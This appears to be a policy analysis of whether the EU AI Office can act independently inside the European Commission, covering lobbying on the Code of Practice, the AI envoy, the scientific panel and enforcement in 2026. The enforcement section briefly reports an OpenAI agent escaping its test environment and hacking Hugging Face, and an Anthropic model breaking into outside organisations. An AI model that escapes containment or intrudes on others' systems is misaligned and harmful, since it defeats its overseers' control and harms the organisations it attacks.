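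Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on warnings from the independent scientific panel until its own full powers began. But when the Commission announced Abate's appointment at the end of July 2026, it said the panel had only "recently" held its first meeting. For most of the year, then, the Office's specialists had to judge what the companies told them without advice from the panel or a lead scientific adviser.

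## Whether an office inside the Commission can be independent

Critics of the AI Office's position inside the Commission worried that commissioners could tell it to treat a company leniently, that the companies it supervises could shape its rules, and that promoting AI could make it reluctant to restrict AI. Making the Office a separate agency would mainly reduce the risk of interference by commissioners.

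### Political instructions

The law does not protect the Office from political instructions. EU officials are barred from taking orders from governments or companies, but they must follow their superiors' instructions. A commissioner who wanted to delay a case could do so through the normal chain of command.

Trade is one likely reason for a commissioner to try to influence the Office's cases. The College that would fine an American AI company also negotiates tariffs with the United States. The US government wrote to the Commission in spring 2025 to object to the Code of Practice, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Nobody has shown that a commissioner ever ordered the Office to drop or soften a case, so the concern is that the structure allows it.

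The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has protection from the Commission that the AI Office lacks. Parliament and the Council jointly appoint the Supervisor for five years, and only the Court of Justice can dismiss them. The law requires someone "whose independence is beyond doubt" who will act "with complete independence", as Farrell, Korff and Brown (2025) pointed out in *Open letter to European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen*. The current Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, found the Commission's own use of Microsoft 365 illegal and called on it to suspend the resulting data flows, according to Heise's *Too critical?*. A Commission director could hardly have done that. But the AI Office supervises companies, so it needs less protection from the Commission than a body that supervises the Commission itself.

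Politics played a part in the Supervisor's selection despite the office's formal independence. In January 2025 Parliament's civil liberties committee heard four candidates and voted. Bruno Gencarelli, a Commission official, came first with 32 votes and Wiewiórowski second with 26, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs choose Bruno Gencarelli as top candidate for EU data protection watchdog*. The member states preferred Wiewiórowski, and two rounds of negotiations failed, as Agence Europe reported in *European Parliament and EU Council unable to agree on appointment*.

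In June, Farrell and her co-signatories complained that the Commission had used secret criteria to draw up the shortlist for European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), and that the apparent favourite would supervise his own employer. Euronews (2025) reported that the Ombudsman later opened an inquiry, but only into the Commission's failure to answer a letter about the process. In early December 2026, the EDPS website still listed Wiewiórowski as Supervisor, two years after his term should have ended. MEPs had wanted a public hearing for the head of the AI Office too. The Supervisor's case suggests that a hearing makes the choice more open, but that a joint appointment can end in deadlock.

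Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but the Act has no equivalent sentence for the AI Office. Even Article 70 gives much weaker protection than the Supervisor has, because it does not require a fixed term or a separate legal identity. The EU treaties require the Commission as a whole to be independent, but that protects commissioners from national governments and does not protect officials who disagree with a commissioner.

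### The case for staying inside the Commission

Keeping the Office in the Commission subjects it to oversight by elected politicians and the courts. Parliament can question the responsible commissioner and, in an extreme case, dismiss the whole College of Commissioners. Companies can challenge the Commission in court. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) expected some providers to contest the classification of their models as a systemic risk, as Zalando and Amazon had contested their own classification under the EU's platform law.

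These checks work better against too much enforcement than too little. A company can sue over a fine, but outsiders would find it much harder to challenge the Commission's failure to open an investigation. Dismissing the College takes two-thirds of the votes cast, which makes it impractical in a dispute over one AI model.

The Commission also has experience enforcing competition law and the platform rules against some of the same companies, and it has fined Google billions of euros. It therefore has lawyers who know how to build a case that survives in court. Commissioners approve enforcement decisions under those laws too, so the political risk is not new or specific to AI.

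A rule of EU law known as the Meroni doctrine also limits what an agency could decide. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private-law bodies run a scheme for scrap metal. An Italian steel company, Meroni, challenged the payments required under the scheme, and in 1958 the Court of Justice ruled in its favour. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can check their use against objective criteria. The institution may not delegate broad discretion that amounts to making policy, because this would shift responsibility to a body the treaties had not entrusted with it.

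The doctrine would complicate an AI agency but not rule it out. In 2014 the Court let the EU's securities markets agency keep its power to ban short selling in emergencies, because the legislation set precise conditions and courts could review the bans. An AI agency could probably test models, demand documents and fine companies that withheld them. Ordering a company to withdraw a model would be legally riskier, because the agency would have to weigh an uncertain danger against the economic cost. The EU could leave that decision to the Commission, as it does with medicines, which the European Medicines Agency assesses and the Commission authorises.

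A new agency would also have taken years to set up. The Commission proposed an anti-money-laundering authority in 2021, lawmakers adopted the regulation in 2024, and the authority is due to start supervising financial firms directly in 2028. At that pace, an AI agency proposed in early 2024 would not have supervised anyone until about 2031. The delay was a good reason to put the office inside the Commission at first, but it becomes a less convincing reason to keep it there as time passes.

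Novelli and colleagues preferred a hybrid, with a Commission department working alongside one or more agencies. They also noted that most EU agencies keep strong ties to their "parent" department, so a separate legal identity may change less in practice than on paper.

### Industry access to the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice gave industry its first big opportunity to influence the Office's work. In July 2024 seven MEPs, including van Sparrentak, objected to the Commission's plan to involve only model providers at first, according to the Dutch technology site Computable. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, also signed the objection. ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) quoted the MEPs' warning that the plan would let companies define the practices "on their own terms".

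Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU's AI Office to make open call for help* that Breton replied that drafting would be based on an open call, which might come as early as the following week. The MEPs may have changed the plan, or Breton may have described one that was nearly ready. The European Commission invited civil society, academics, rights holders and other businesses to apply by 25 August, and about 1,000 participants joined. In the same call, the Commission promised providers separate workshops with the chairs drafting the Code, and all participants the minutes.

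The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigated the process in spring 2025, using interviews and leaked lobbying papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the providers invited to the workshops. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and sources said the promised minutes never reached them. In the larger meetings, these organisations had to submit questions in advance and could react only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft, when the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

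Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunities "through the same channels". His claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own call, which offered the workshops only to providers. There was a reasonable case for the workshops, since providers would have to follow the Code and know most about their models. But the minutes were the safeguard for everyone else, and the Office broke its promise if it did not send them.

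Access also seems to have continued until the drafting ended. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access in the final stage. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) noted that other participants praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical for many to follow.

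The dispute over content was more serious. The third draft of the Code moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that providers must assess to a list of optional ones. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft had asked for this change in identical wording. In March 2025 eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen in protest. They included Benifei, all three MEPs who had asked about the Office's director, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states. They argued that the Act requires providers to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and that a code cannot narrow a law. ANSA (2025) reported that they asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary. It is unclear how Virkkunen replied.

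The final Code partly met their demands. Providers have to consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but the only four dangers they must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Benifei and McNamara said lobbying and geopolitics had shaped the drafting but the result still balanced the demands of industry and civil society, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

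The lobbying papers are good evidence of what the companies wanted, but they do not prove that lobbying caused the change. The chairs were outside experts and may have agreed with the companies' argument. The companies also had leverage because the Code is voluntary and Meta was threatening not to sign, and a separate agency would have needed those signatures just as much.

The consultants who helped the Office run the process drew a separate complaint. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while it was working on the Code. Another, the think tank CEPS, had Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Euronews (2025) reported in June that the campaign groups had prepared a complaint to the Ombudsman, but its outcome is unclear. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest,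 though they could compromise the consultants. According to insiders, the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments, so any influence was probably indirect.

### Promoting and policing AI

In their article on the scientific adviser, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations questioned "bundling innovation, safety, and regulation" in one organisation when these aims often conflict. They suggested that if the Office could not recruit outside scientists, it might have to concentrate on regulation. A new European research institution, the "CERN for AI" that von der Leyen had proposed in July 2024, could then take over AI development.

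The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought promotion had weakened its safety work. The AI Office has a similar conflict because the same director is responsible for the uptake of AI and for investigations that could take a popular model off the market.

The conflict is smaller than in the nuclear case, though, because most of the leading models are American and the Office's promotional work is meant to help European industry. Strict enforcement against OpenAI would not obviously hurt that work, and American companies might suspect the Office of favouring their European rivals. The conflict would be sharper over a European provider such as France's Mistral, because the Office supervises its models and the EU wants it to succeed. Splitting the Office would put promotion and enforcement under different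 managers, but if both halves stayed in DG CONNECT, they would still report to the same director-general and commissioner.

### The AI envoy

The choice of Siemens chairman Snabe as AI envoy in June 2026 revived the argument about industry influence. Euronews reported that Benifei and 40 other centre-left MEPs asked in a priority question what would prevent "privileged access and undue influence" by one company. Some lawmakers said Siemens had tried to weaken the AI Act during negotiations.

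The Commission replied that the post was unpaid and would end in March 2027, and that Snabe had suspended his membership of the advisory boards of Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai. It did not consider his role at Siemens a conflict of interest. Regnier said the Commission was "fully behind the AI Act" and that the envoy was there for "the other side", meaning innovation.

Four campaign groups complained in June and had still received no answer when the Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, 2026). The Ombudsman asked the Commission to remedy its failure to reply (MLex, *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman*, 2026). That request does not decide whether Snabe has a conflict of interest.

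Snabe advises the Commission. He does not work for the AI Office and has no say in its investigations. The dispute therefore gives some reason to doubt that the Commission's leadership worries enough about industry ties, but little evidence of how the Office treats the companies it supervises.

### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed the 60 members of the scientific panel on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. They nominated their own chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which companies had lost control of their models.

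The panel's alerts make it harder for the Office to ignore a danger quietly. But the Commission chooses the panel's members and can decline to act on an alert. It also kept Abate on the list after hiring him, which made the panel less distinct from the Office.

### The 2026 reform

The Digital Omnibus gave lawmakers a chance to change the Office's status. The Commission proposed the reform in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026. The final law strengthened the Office but gave it no separate legal identity or protection from instructions. Parliament had complained about the Office's leadership in 2024, yet it voted for a reform that kept the Office inside the Commission. The reform mainly aimed to simplify the rules, so the vote does not prove that most MEPs were content with this arrangement.

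The reform made independence more important in one respect, because it moved the supervision of some AI systems from national authorities, which Article 70 requires to act independently, to the AI Office, which has no such requirement. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the exceptions to this transfer include AI for law enforcement, border management and the courts.

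### Enforcement in autumn 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

The Office then faced a harder case that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies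 had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

By 6 December the Commission had not taken an enforcement decision against OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January, but a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

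The requests show that the Office will press two of the most powerful American AI companies, even though the US government opposes the EU's digital rules. But asking questions carries little political risk. A fine or an order to restrict a model would be a better test, because either could provoke retaliation against other European industries. In November, campaigners, researchers and two MEPs urged EU leaders to be ready to take such steps.

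The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. If the Commission dropped the cases for that reason, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had acted on legal doubts or under political pressure. Publishing its reasoning would help, but the Act does not require it to explain why it has not opened an investigation.
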